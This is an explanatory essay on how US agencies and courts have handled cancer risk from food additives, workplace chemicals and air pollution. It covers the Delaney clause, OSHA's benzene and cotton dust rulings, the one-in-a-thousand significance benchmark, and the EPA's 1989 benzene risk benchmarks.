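In 1977 the FDA moved to ban a plastic soda bottle because it expected traces of a probable carcinogen to seep into the drink, at levels too low to detect. A federal appeals court ruled in *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979) that the agency could disregard a migrating substance if the amount clearly presented no health concern. The next year the FDA approved lead acetate, a carcinogen in animals, for hair dye. A tracer study had found that the body absorbed half a microgram of lead with each application, while a person's blood normally contains at least 35 micrograms. In 1982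 the agency decided that the cancer ban did not apply to a carcinogenic impurity if the additive as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

Only additives that were themselves carcinogens remained. By 1983 the FDA had found six such colours, and its commissioner recommended banning them. The cosmetics industry appealed to the White House budget office and to the health secretary, Margaret Heckler. In June 1985 the FDA announced that the clause allowed de minimis risks. According to Cooper, there was overwhelming evidence that Heckler or someone on her staff had overruled the FDA's scientists. Cooper thought the new policy sensible but warned that a court might overturn it, and wanted Congress to make the change instead.

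The FDA approved two of the colours, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics, with estimated lifetime cancer risks of at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If every American had used the orange dye, there would have been about a one in 80 chance of one extra cancer in the country. The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In 1987, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, the same appeals court that had decided the Monsanto case accepted that the risks were trivial, but ruled that Congress had left the agency no room to make an exception for them.

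The EPA lost a similar case five years later. The law treated some pesticide residues in processed food as additives, so a residue could be legal on a fresh tomato and illegal once concentrated in tomato paste. The EPA had allowed four carcinogenic pesticides in processed food because it considered the risks negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court held that the clause forbade this. The EPA (1995) later announced that it would revoke or deny permission for any pesticide use that fell under the ban.

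Farmers and food companies now faced the loss of many common pesticides. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticides from the Delaney clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them in both raw and processed food. The House committee behind the bill expected the EPA to keep treating a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible. Congress left the ban on carcinogenic additives and colours unchanged.

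### A flat ban or a limit on risk

In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3, a dye in sweets, cakes and some medicines. High doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, through a hormonal mechanism that the FDA said does not occur in people. The agency had banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990 for the same reason but left it in food for another 35 years, until consumer groups petitioned for its removal. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using it.

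Opponents of the ban consider such decisions absurd. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform*, the FDA withdrew several synthetic flavourings in 2018 even though its own published risk assessments had found them harmless. Some of these chemicals also occur naturally in food, where the clause does not apply. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* argues that carcinogens are common in ordinary food and vary greatly in strength, so a sensible policy would consider how potent they are and how much of them people eat. Strictness can also do harm if it replaces an uncertain risk with a known one. When the FDA moved against the plastic soda bottles, for example, it could not take into account that glass bottles injure more people.

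Defenders of the ban can reply that a risk estimate is only as reliable as the dose-response curve behind it. Rodricks quotes Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute, who wrote in 1977 that no existing method could reliably predict human cancer rates from animal studies. Rodricks agreed but thought the objection missed the point, since any limit above zero accepts some risk and an estimate at least gives an idea of how much. His argument is strong when applied to contaminants such as aflatoxin, which nobody can remove entirely, but weaker for a dye, which a company can leave out with little loss to the consumer.

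A flat rule is also easier to enforce against an unwilling agency. Public Citizen only had to show that the FDA had found the dyes to cause cancer in animals, and did not have to dispute the agency's risk estimates. Environmental groups used the clause again in a petition against methylene chloride, a solvent in the ink that marks fruit and vegetables. The FDA revoked that use in November 2026, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). In 1985, the agency had relied on its own judgement of the risk and did not change the limit on residues of the same solvent in decaffeinated coffee.

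But a flat rule lasts only where people can tolerate the result. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then a popular sweetener, because rats had developed bladder cancer on diets containing several percent saccharin. The public was furious, and Congress suspended the ban within the year. Congress has overridden the clause for a sweetener that millions of people wanted and for pesticides that farmers needed, but has kept it for colours and flavourings, which are easier to replace.

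The FDA is now trying to widen a different exemption. Since 1995 it has let manufacturers skip the usual safety review for packaging chemicals that make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, unless there is evidence that they cause cancer. In October 2026 it proposed extending this exemption to chemicals added directly to food (Main Street Independent, *FDA proposes allowing some chemicals into food without safety review*, 2026). In *FDA's Worrisome Proposal on Toxins in Food Additives*, Farber (2026) considers parts of the proposal reasonable but warns that it could expand the use of toxic additives. The Delaney clause would still bar any additive that the FDA finds to cause cancer, but with fewer reviews the agency might be less likely to discover which additives do.

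## OSHA and the benzene ruling of 1980

The courts held the FDA to the letter of the Delaney clause, but in 1980 the US Supreme Court read a condition into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that the text does not contain. It ruled that limits on toxic substances may address only significant risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces the limits, must now show that a risk is significant before it can tighten a limit. OSHA has come to treat one extra death per 1,000 workers as clearly significant, yet most of its limits on chemicals in workplace air still date from 1971.

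### A tenfold cut in the benzene limit

Benzene is a liquid in motor fuels and solvents. It evaporates readily, so workers mostly inhale it. In 1971 OSHA adopted a private standards body's limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. Experts thought this limit was low enough to prevent blood disorders other than cancer. By 1976 OSHA's research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had concluded that benzene also causes leukaemia. In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm.

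Nearly all the evidence came from much higher exposures, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted. Turkish shoemakers with leukaemia had worked in air containing 150 to 650 ppm. At two factories in Ohio, NIOSH found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, compared with an expected 1.4. It first reported that exposures there had generally been no higher than 15 ppm, but it had relied on a report from 1946, when inspectors considered 100 ppm safe. Measurements at one of the factories had reached 1,000 ppm.

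Only one study, by Dow Chemical, found more leukaemia than expected among workers exposed to less than 10 ppm of benzene. Three of the 594 workers had died of leukaemia, compared with 0.2 expected deaths. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one in 900 such groups. The main difficulty was attributing the deaths to benzene, because the three workers had probably handled other carcinogens and Dow had found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to far more benzene.

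OSHA did not try to estimate the risk at 10 ppm. It applied its general policy on carcinogens, which led to the new limit in four steps:

1. Benzene causes leukaemia in people.
2. Industry had not proved that any level of exposure was safe.
3. OSHA therefore assumed that every exposure carried some risk.
4. The Act calls for protection "to the extent feasible", so employers had to reduce exposure as far as they could without ruining their industry.

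The figure of 1 ppm had a practical origin. NIOSH had first chosen it for vinyl chloride because simple instruments could not detect much less. For benzene, a lower limit might also have forced employers to remove the traces present in ordinary air. When OSHA consulted the public, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, around $200 million on running costs in the first year and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene. The rule exempted 795,000 petrol station workers. Oil companies and other firms sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the limit before the case reached the Supreme Court.

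### How the justices divided

Five of the nine justices voted against the new limit, but they did not all agree on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had more support than any other opinion on the winning side but fell short of a majority.

Stevens relied on the Act's definition of a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He argued that a workplace can be safe and still carry some risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling these activities unsafe. A workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm. OSHA must therefore find that such a risk exists, and that a new rule would reduce it, before it decides how strict the rule should be.

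The burden of proof was on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. Its policy had instead required industry to prove that a safe level existed. Stevens worried that this policy would let OSHA order employers to reduce exposure to each of the 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens listed by NIOSH to the lowest feasible level, however small the danger. He also pointed out that OSHA had excused employers from giving medical examinations to workers exposed to less than 0.5 ppm of benzene, although its policy implied that some of those workers were at risk.

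The plurality said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", so OSHA did not need a precise estimate and could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. Stevens wrote that if the odds were one in a billion that someone would die of cancer from "taking a drink of chlorinated water", the risk clearly could not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. In a footnote, he agreed with the dissent that evidence can establish how large a risk is, but that calling it significant is largely a policy judgement. OSHA therefore needed evidence for its estimate but had more freedom to decide how much risk was too much.

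Chief Justice Warren Burger joined this opinion and added that courts should not replace the agency's policy judgement with their own. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what quantifying a risk "sufficiently" meant. Justice Lewis Powell accepted the need for a significance finding, but thought expert opinion could support such a finding where no reasonable calculation was possible. He also wanted OSHA to show that a rule's costs were in reasonable proportion to its benefits.

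Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit for a different reason. He wrote that Congress had avoided the hard choice between workers' lives and industry's money, and had unconstitutionally passed it to an official. He called the feasibility requirement "a legislative mirage" in which each member of Congress could see whatever he liked.

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented for the remaining four justices. The Act told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", and he thought the plurality had invented a further condition. His strongest objection was that putting the burden of proof on OSHA would leave workers bearing the risk for the many years it would take to get good evidence on the effects of 10 ppm. Leukaemia can appear more than 20 years after exposure, few employers had measured benzene in the past, and many had only recently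 been required to approach 10 ppm. He argued that requiring OSHA to quantify the risk without that evidence would either paralyse the agency or make it "deceive the public" with arbitrary calculations.

The disagreement was narrower than Marshall's language suggests. Powell agreed with Marshall and the other dissenters that OSHA could regulate a risk that nobody could quantify, so five justices accepted this point. Stevens replied that OSHA had not shown that even a rough estimate was impossible, because its policy gave it no reason to attempt one. That is a fair criticism of how OSHA wrote the rule, but it did not supply the data that Marshall had said were missing.

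### Two deaths every six years

One witness had attempted an estimate. Speaking for industry, he calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death per 90,000 workers a year, or one in 2,000 for someone who works for 45 years. The same estimate can look negligible or serious depending on the period:

| Who is at risk, and for how long | Risk |
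|---|---|
| One worker, one working day | 1 in 22.5 million |
| One worker, one year | 1 in 90,000 |
| One worker, 45 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| All 30,000 workers, 45 years | 15 deaths |

Over 45 years the risk is one in 2,000. That is half the one-in-a-thousand risk that Stevens said a reasonable person might find significant, and 500 times the one-in-a-million lifetime risk that the FDA had adopted for residues in meat three years earlier.

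Stevens's two examples aren't directly comparable, because one gives the risk from a single drink of water and the other gives the risk from regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about one in 8,000, well above what the FDA regarded as insignificant. The two risks are therefore much closer than they look, and a regulator cannot use them as the ends of a scale without first choosing a period of exposure.

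The witness told the hearing that his figure came from "a lousy set of data" and was slightly better than a guess. He had assumed, for example, that the quarter of the Ohio workers whom NIOSH could not trace were alive and would never develop leukaemia. He had also assumed that exposures in Ohio were around 100 ppm. If they were lower, benzene was more dangerous per part per million than he calculated. Marshall listed several such assumptions, most of which would make the estimate too low if they were wrong.

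OSHA could have rejected the estimate as too low, or accepted it and argued that two deaths every six years were too many. It argued something like the first, but ultimately insisted that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit either way. The plurality would not uphold the rule on grounds that OSHA had not clearly given, and did not say whether a risk of one in 2,000 would have been significant.

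### Cost and the cotton dust ruling

The plurality did not decide whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. The Court answered that question a year later in a case about cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung disease. OSHA had set a limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre for yarn manufacturing. It estimated that 13 percent of workers would still develop at least the mildest form of the disease at that limit, compared with 25 percent at the 500 micrograms that industry proposed. Unions wanted 100 micrograms, but OSHA judged that the industry was not technically capable of meeting that limit.

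The textile companies argued that the benefits had to be in reasonable proportion to the costs. Justice William Brennan rejected this argument, writing for a majority in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). He held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote "to the extent feasible", and had placed workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a limit is economically feasible if it does not threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure.

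Under the two rulings, OSHA cannot tighten a limit unless it first finds that the risk is significant, even if tightening the limit would cost almost nothing. Once it makes that finding, it must require as much protection as the industry can achieve, even if the last improvements would fail a cost-benefit test. Employers therefore have a strong reason to fight over the finding.

### One death per thousand workers

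Like Mantel and Bryan's one in 100 million, Stevens's one in a thousand was an example that became a working figure. OSHA acknowledges that the ruling does not require it to use the figure, but its general policy has been to treat one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. Stevens did not specify a period, but Burger's opinion supports OSHA's choice of a working life, because he described the risk to someone who spends an entire career at the highest permitted exposure.

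OSHA's calculation resembles the FDA's for carcinogens. OSHA selects the best studies of workers or animals, fits a curve to the results and uses it to estimate the risk from 45 years of exposure at various levels, many lower than anyone has studied. It tests how much the estimate depends on its assumptions and sends the assessment to outside reviewers. If the risk at the current exposure limit is above one in a thousand, OSHA finds it significant.

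By 1987 OSHA had new data on benzene, including animal results that had not been available for the first rule. It estimated that exposure to 10 ppm over a career would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) added a short-term limit of 5 ppm and medical checks, and restored the 1 ppm limit, which this time stayed in force.

The new limit was still far from safe by OSHA's own test. *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), an article in the occupational hygiene magazine The Synergist, reports that OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm but did not set a lower limit because it did not think one was feasible. That predicted risk is ten times the level OSHA calls clearly significant, and 20 times the industry witness's figure from the 1970s. NIOSH recommended 0.1 ppm, which would have reduced the predicted deaths to about one per 1,000 workers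 if risk falls in proportion to dose.

OSHA followed the same pattern with silica dust, which workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete. In 2016 it halved the limit for most factories to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. It estimated the lifetime risk of death from lung cancer at 11 to 54 per 1,000 at the old limit and 5 to 23 per 1,000 at the new one. Silica also causes fatal lung scarring and kidney disease. For hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen that workers encounter in welding and metal plating, OSHA estimated more than 10 lung cancers per 1,000 workers at a limit of 5 micrograms per cubic metre. In each case the risk was above one in a thousand, which justified a new rule, and feasibility then determined how strict the rule could be.

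The one-in-a-thousand figure is therefore a trigger for action, not a level of risk that OSHA promises to achieve. It is not a minimum for significance either, since OSHA suggested in its formaldehyde rule that a risk approaching six in a million, more than 150 times smaller, could be significant. OSHA has never said exactly where between these two figures significance ends. The Synergist article warns of "risk creep", since someone who accepts one death per thousand may find it easier to accept two or three. The risks that remain under OSHA's rules give some support to this worry, though the agency attributes them to feasibility and does not call them acceptable.

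A worker exposed to benzene at the legal limit may face a risk 10,000 times the one-in-a-million risk that the FDA allows for a residue in meat. Defenders of this gap usually argue that workers are paid and know something about the danger, whereas people who eat meat have not agreed to the risk. Both arguments are weak for a worker with few other jobs to choose from. The EPA set a different threshold when it regulated benzene in outdoor air.

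### The attempt to update 428 limits at once

In its first two years OSHA could adopt existing standards without public hearings. In 1971 it adopted about 400 limits that the Labor Department had applied to government contractors. These came from a list that a private body, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, had published in 1968. OSHA added about 25 from another standards body. Congress expected the agency to keep improving these limits, but by 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 new standards for specific substances.

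The limits were based mostly on immediate effects such as irritation, because little was known about diseases that take decades to appear. A limit could be far too high. The one for butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, was 1,000 ppm until OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to 1,3-Butadiene* (1996) reduced it to 1 ppm, based on both human and animal studies.

OSHA calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use one at a time would take decades, so in 1989 it issued a single rule for 428 substances. The rule tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. OSHA started from the hygienists' more recent list, discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms. It estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. For most substances, it looked for studies that showed harm below the old limit, then chose a lower limit without calculating the risk. It often did this by applying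 a safety factor, as toxicologists do for food additives.

Industry groups objected that the rule lumped too many substances together and left too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, argued that many limits were too weak. It also complained that OSHA had considered only substances for which the hygienists recommended a stricter limit. According to OSHA (1993), this left another 168 listed substances unreviewed.

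In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA could combine many substances in one rule, but that each limit had to be justified separately. For most of the substances, the agency had summarised some studies and then declared the risk significant, without estimating its size or explaining why the evidence supported the limit it chose. The limit for bismuth telluride, for instance, seemed to rest on one study in which animals had shown almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration.

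The judges also objected that OSHA had used different safety factors for different substances without explaining how it chose them, though they did not rule out such factors in principle. A conventional factor is enough for a food agency, which only has to find a safe dose, but OSHA first has to show that workers face a significant risk, which a safety factor does not measure.

OSHA expected 3.7 deaths per 1,000 workers at its new limit for carbon tetrachloride and 40 per 1,000 at its limit for vinyl bromide, both carcinogens. It described both risks as significant but failed to set stricter limits. It said it had lacked the time and resources for a detailed analysis, and did not claim that stricter limits were unfeasible.

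The court struck down all 428 limits, although industry and unions had challenged only 23. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She wanted the court to leave the unchallenged limits in force and send only the others back to OSHA. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court. OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

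OSHA tried again in 1995 on a much smaller scale. It picked 60 substances, narrowed them to 20 and studied seven in detail for several years, but issued no rule for any of the seven. For some, exposures had already fallen or companies had introduced controls voluntarily, and for others, assessing feasibility would have taken too many staff. By 2014 OSHA had limits for about 470 substances, most of them unchanged since 1971, while American companies were using roughly 8,000 chemicals in significant amounts.

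### How much of the delay the ruling caused

The benzene ruling clearly made new limits harder to set. OSHA had to estimate risks that it had previously assumed, and the judges in the 1992 case cited the plurality opinion throughout their decision. OSHA says the analysis that courts require slows it down and makes it difficult to address the worst dangers first. The US Government Accountability Office found that standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and one took 19. The silica rule also took about 19 years, from its first appearance on OSHA's agenda in 1997 to its publication in 2016.

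But much of OSHA's work in setting a limit has little to do with significance. The agency must also show that employers can meet the limit with available technology and can afford to do so. The 1992 court required this evidence for each industry and rejected figures that covered whole sectors of the economy. The Act requires limits to be "feasible", so OSHA would have had to show this even if Marshall had won in 1980. A chemical used in 20 industries may need 20 feasibility analyses but only one estimate of its toxicity.

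OSHA was also slow before 1980, and some of its later caution was its own choice. The plurality had allowed rough estimates and cautious assumptions, and the 1992 judges asked the agency to quantify or explain each risk only "to some reasonable degree". OSHA says it responded with "a conservative course" and developed a far more rigorous method. Having lost two major cases, OSHA had good reason to over-prepare, but each more elaborate assessment also raised expectations for the next one.

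OSHA issued its first rule limiting benzene exposure in 1978 and the replacement in 1987. Litigation took up the first two of those nine years, and the other seven went into new research, analysis and rulemaking. The ruling made this work necessary but did not require OSHA to do it so slowly. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation of occupational exposure to benzene* estimates that about 9,600 people were working at between 1 and 10 ppm during the delay, and another 370 at higher levels. From three studies of exposed workers, it projects that exposure at 10 ppm would eventually cause between 44 and 152 extra leukaemia deaths.

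Slow rulemaking left exposure limits frozen because OSHA had to justify any change. If it lacks the evidence or staff to do so, the 1971 limit stays in force, whether or not anyone could defend it today. Nobody had to make a significance finding for most of those limits. If the law had made old limits expire unless OSHA renewed them, both employers and the agency would have been under pressure to produce data. Food additives avoided this problem because the burden of proof was on the companies.

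The limits are therefore easy to challenge in court but very hard to revise. Companies and unions have both sued OSHA and won, but a victory for workers does not give them a stricter limit. When the union joined the challenge to the 1989 rule because it considered the rule too weak, its members ended up with the even weaker limits of 1971.

### Recent challenges to OSHA's authority

In 2014, OSHA asked for ideas on how to get out of this position, but it has not updated the limits as a group since. It can still regulate one substance at a time, as it did with silica in a rule that a federal appeals court upheld in 2017. Since then, the more serious legal challenges have been about how much power the agency has overall.

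In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule that would have required large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or regularly tested. The majority held that Congress had empowered OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, not those of daily life in general. In June 2024 the Court ended the long-standing practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The judges in 1992 had relied on that practice when they allowed OSHA to cover hundreds of substances in a single rule, so a company could now reopen even the part of that case that OSHA had won.

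A contractor from Ohio went further, arguing, much as Rehnquist had, that Congress had unconstitutionally given OSHA the power to make law. An appeals court rejected this in 2023, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, although Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch wanted to take it. In 1980, Stevens had read "significant" into the Act partly because, without some such limit, Congress might have handed over more power than the Constitution allows. The requirement to show significant risk has made it hard for OSHA to tighten its exposure limits, but it may also help protect OSHA's authority to set them.

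## EPA's benzene rule and the range of accepted cancer risk

Benzene also escapes into outdoor air from chemical plants, storage tanks and the plants that make coke for steelworks. The EPA regulates these emissions under the Clean Air Act. In 1989, two years after OSHA restored its workplace limit, the EPA decided that it would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 for the person most exposed to a source of pollution. It would also try to keep as many people as possible below a risk of one in a million. Congress wrote a reference to this policy into the Act a year later.

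### What an "ample margin of safety" requires

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, it borrowed the idea of a margin of safety from engineers, who build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. According to Thompson's *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, applying this idea to public health was new. Congress asked for an "adequate" margin for ordinary air pollutants and an "ample" one for hazardous pollutants, but did not say how large either should be.

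A margin of safety has to be measured from a safe level, but the EPA assumed that carcinogens had no harmless dose. In 1975, when it proposed to regulate vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics, it saw two ways to read the law. It could ban all emissions, which might close an entire industry, or require the best available control technology. It chose the technology, and expected the standard it issued in 1976 to cut emissions by 95 percent.

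The EPA estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, so the standard would leave about one a year at most. It never said whether that remaining risk was significant. One environmental group sued and won a promise of stricter limits, but in 1985 the EPA withdrew its proposal for them because nobody had demonstrated better technology. A second group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in court that the EPA could consider only health, which would mean banning all emissions.

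The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that also refused the FDA a de minimis exception for two cosmetic dyes that year. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States E.P.A.* (1987), Judge Robert Bork rejected both the ban and the EPA's reliance on technology. At the hearing, the judges had asked about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. To the D.C. Circuit, this confirmed that the EPA had put feasibility in the place of health. It ordered the agency to decide in two steps:

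1. The EPA must first decide what level of emissions is "safe", and may consider only health. Safe does not mean free of risk. The agency has to judge which risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live".
2. It must then decide how much further to go to provide an ample margin, and here it may consider cost and technology.

Bork saw scientific uncertainty as the main reason for a margin of safety. He pointed out that the linear no-threshold model predicts a risk from even the smallest dose because the model is a straight line, not because anyone has observed harm at that dose. He left the EPA to decide how large a risk was acceptable.

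In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the notice that contains the benzene rule, the EPA complained that the first step now required it to judge whether a risk was acceptable without considering the benefits of the activity or the feasibility of controls, which anyone would normally consider. The complaint has some merit. People accept the risk of driving largely because they need to get somewhere, and it is hard to say whether the same risk would be acceptable if driving were useless.

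### How the EPA chose its two numbers

In 1988 the EPA asked the public to comment on four ways of taking the first step. Two relied on the risk to the most exposed person, a hypothetical neighbour who breathes the highest predicted concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years.

| Option | What counts as acceptable | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decide case by case, using all the health evidence | Mostly industry |
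| B | At most one cancer a year in total | Almost nobody |
| C | At most 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person | A few commenters from several groups |
| D | At most 1 in a million for the most exposed person | Many citizens, state agencies and public interest groups |

The final policy combined all four approaches. The EPA first presumes that a risk of up to about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person is acceptable, but it can decide otherwise. It also considers the expected number of cancers, how the risk is spread among the population, and how strong the evidence is that the pollutant harms people. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of one in a million, as far as cost and technology reasonably allow.

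The EPA surveyed everyday risks to find out which ones people already accepted. These lifetime risks ranged from one in 10 to one in 10 million. That range includes one in 10,000, but it also includes almost any other benchmark the agency might have considered. The EPA also relied on precedent, since many of its earlier decisions had held the most exposed person's risk to about one in 10,000 or less. The benchmark therefore formalized an existing practice. The EPA stated its value judgement openly but did not derive it from anything more basic.

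The rule had its largest effect on coke plants. The EPA estimated that new controls would reduce the risk to their most exposed neighbours from 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the number of cancers nationwide from about two a year to one every 20 years. The agency required better seals on benzene storage tanks but rejected a further measure that would have prevented one cancer per century at a cost of about $1.3 million a year, or $130 million per cancer. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the EPA expected the rules to cut benzene emissions by 20,000 tons within two years. The agency put the cost at about $16 million a year.

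The EPA applied the benchmark flexibly from the start. For two of the four kinds of source that still emitted benzene, the estimated risk stayed above 1 in 10,000. The EPA accepted 2 in 10,000 at coke plants as close enough, given the uncertainty. It estimated a risk of 6 in 10,000 for leaks from valves, pumps and other equipment, but it had new evidence that actual emissions were much lower and judged that the true risk would be near the benchmark.

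### Individual risk and population risk

Individual risk is the chance that one person gets cancer, and population risk is the number of cancers expected among everyone exposed. If 1,000 people live beside a plant and each has a lifetime risk of one in 10,000, the expected number of cancers is 0.1, so there will probably be none. If 200 million people each have a lifetime risk of one in a million, the expected number is 200, or about three a year. The larger group can expect 2,000 times as many cancers, even though each member's risk is only a hundredth as high.

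A limit on only one of these measures can permit results that few people would defend. Option B's limit of one cancer a year would allow 700 people to each face a one in ten chance of cancer, because that comes to 70 cancers in 70 years. A limit of one in 10,000 on the most exposed person's risk, with no other rule, would allow all 200 million people to face that risk, and about 290 a year would get cancer. Commenters also noticed that the total for an industry depends on where regulators draw its boundaries. An industry that causes two cancers a year would fail option B, but would pass if the EPA split it into two equal categories.

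The EPA's estimates for equipment leaks show that the two measures can support very different conclusions. About a million people had a lifetime risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and one cancer was expected among them every 25 years. Among the other 200 million or so, whose risk was below one in a million, one cancer was expected every five years. So about five out of six cancers would occur among people who count as well protected under the policy, although their average lifetime risk was about one in 14 million.

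The limit for the most exposed person exists mainly for fairness. Around coke plants, about 100 people would still have a risk above one in 10,000 after the rule took effect, and together they could expect one cancer in 5,000 years. Reducing their risk further would barely change the national total of cancers. But they face more risk than anyone else, and regulators who considered only totals would ignore them.

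Comparisons between risks often go wrong because one figure is an average and the other is a maximum. Some commenters argued that Americans accept a lifetime risk of about 5 in 1,000 of dying in a car accident, so they should accept a risk of more than 1 in 10,000 from benzene. The EPA replied that the figure for cars is an average, which in a city of two million means about 150 deaths a year. If the most exposed neighbour of a factory in the same city had a risk of 5 in 1,000, nearly everyone else's risk would be far smaller, and the factory would cause much less than one death a year.

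The same confusion affects the one-in-a-million figure. The FDA had chosen it for residues in meat, which nearly everyone in the country eats. Option D would have applied it to one hypothetical person at the factory fence. That is a much stricter rule, because everyone farther away would have an even lower risk.

### Value choices inside the estimate

The estimate for the most exposed person is deliberately high, since hardly anyone spends 70 years at the most polluted spot near a plant. In *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, Belzer (1991), an economist in the White House budget office, which reviews federal regulations, objected that scientists were hiding the choice of safety margin in a series of technical assumptions. He argued that the size of the margin is a value judgement that accountable officials should make openly.

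In a typical assessment based on animal tests, analysts might use results from the most sensitive species, strain and sex and disregard the others. They then convert the animal dose to a human one. Scaling by the body's surface area gives a risk 7 to 12 times as high as scaling by weight, and the EPA's guidelines required using surface area in nearly all cases. Finally, analysts choose a curve to extrapolate to low doses. When OSHA tried five curves for cadmium, a toxic metal, two gave a risk of around one in 1,000 near the proposed limit and another two gave a risk of practically zero.

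When a risk estimate rests on several cautious assumptions, their effects multiply. If each of four assumptions triples the estimate, the result is 81 times too high, and a true risk of one in 810,000 appears as one in 10,000. The size of the overestimate varies from chemical to chemical, so officials can't correct for it with a single factor. An agency may therefore spend its effort on the substance with the most cautious assessment before it addresses a more dangerous one.

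Belzer wanted analysts to publish a best estimate, or a range of estimates with probabilities, and leave the safety margin to officials. Commenters on the benzene rule had asked for much the same. The EPA replied that its data were too poor to support reliable probabilities, and that a "most plausible" figure would no longer show the maximum risk to people living next to a plant. The lack of data is a real obstacle, but the second reason is weaker, because the agency could have published both figures. When the EPA decided that its own estimate for equipment leaks was too high, it had no recalculated figure, so outsiders could not check how large the correction should have been.

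No method would remove value judgements altogether. Even someone who prefers a best estimate has to choose a dose-response curve. *Risk Analysis and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Environmental Regulations* (Schierow, 1994), a report for Congress, notes that the National Academy of Sciences counted 50 choices in a risk analysis that science alone cannot settle.

Some of the EPA's choices make the estimate lower. The agency normally counts only the emissions that a particular rule covers. Someone who lives near five kinds of plant, each with a risk of one in 10,000, could therefore face a combined risk of one in 2,000 without any plant exceeding the benchmark. The agency said it could consider other sources where this was practical but would not do so routinely.

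### What agencies did in practice

Commenters who favoured one in 10,000 could cite evidence that federal agencies already behaved as if they had such a limit. Travis, Richter and colleagues (*Cancer risk management*, 1987) collected 132 federal decisions on carcinogens for which the agency had estimated the risk before deciding whether to regulate. They took the estimates from official notices and supporting documents and did not correct them, because they wanted to know how officials responded to the estimates they had. They plotted individual risk against the expected number of deaths and looked for levels at which agencies always or never acted.

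| People exposed | Agencies acted on every risk above | Agencies acted on no risk below |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | About 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The whole US population | About 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Between these levels, the decision depended mostly on cost. Agencies regulated a risk if saving a life would cost less than about $2 million, and otherwise did not. When they declined to regulate a risk below the lower level, they usually explained that too few people would be harmed. The EPA, for instance, declined to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make phosphorus because the expected number of deaths was very small, though it admitted that the risk to the most exposed person was relatively high.

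Travis and colleagues found the agencies surprisingly consistent, but their test allowed a lot of disagreement. For small groups, the risk level at which agencies always acted was 40 times the level below which they never did, and for the whole population it was about 300 times. The finding about cost rests on only 23 chemicals. About a third of the estimates of total deaths came from multiplying the highest individual risk by the entire population, which exaggerates the total. The study also could not include risks that no agency had estimated.

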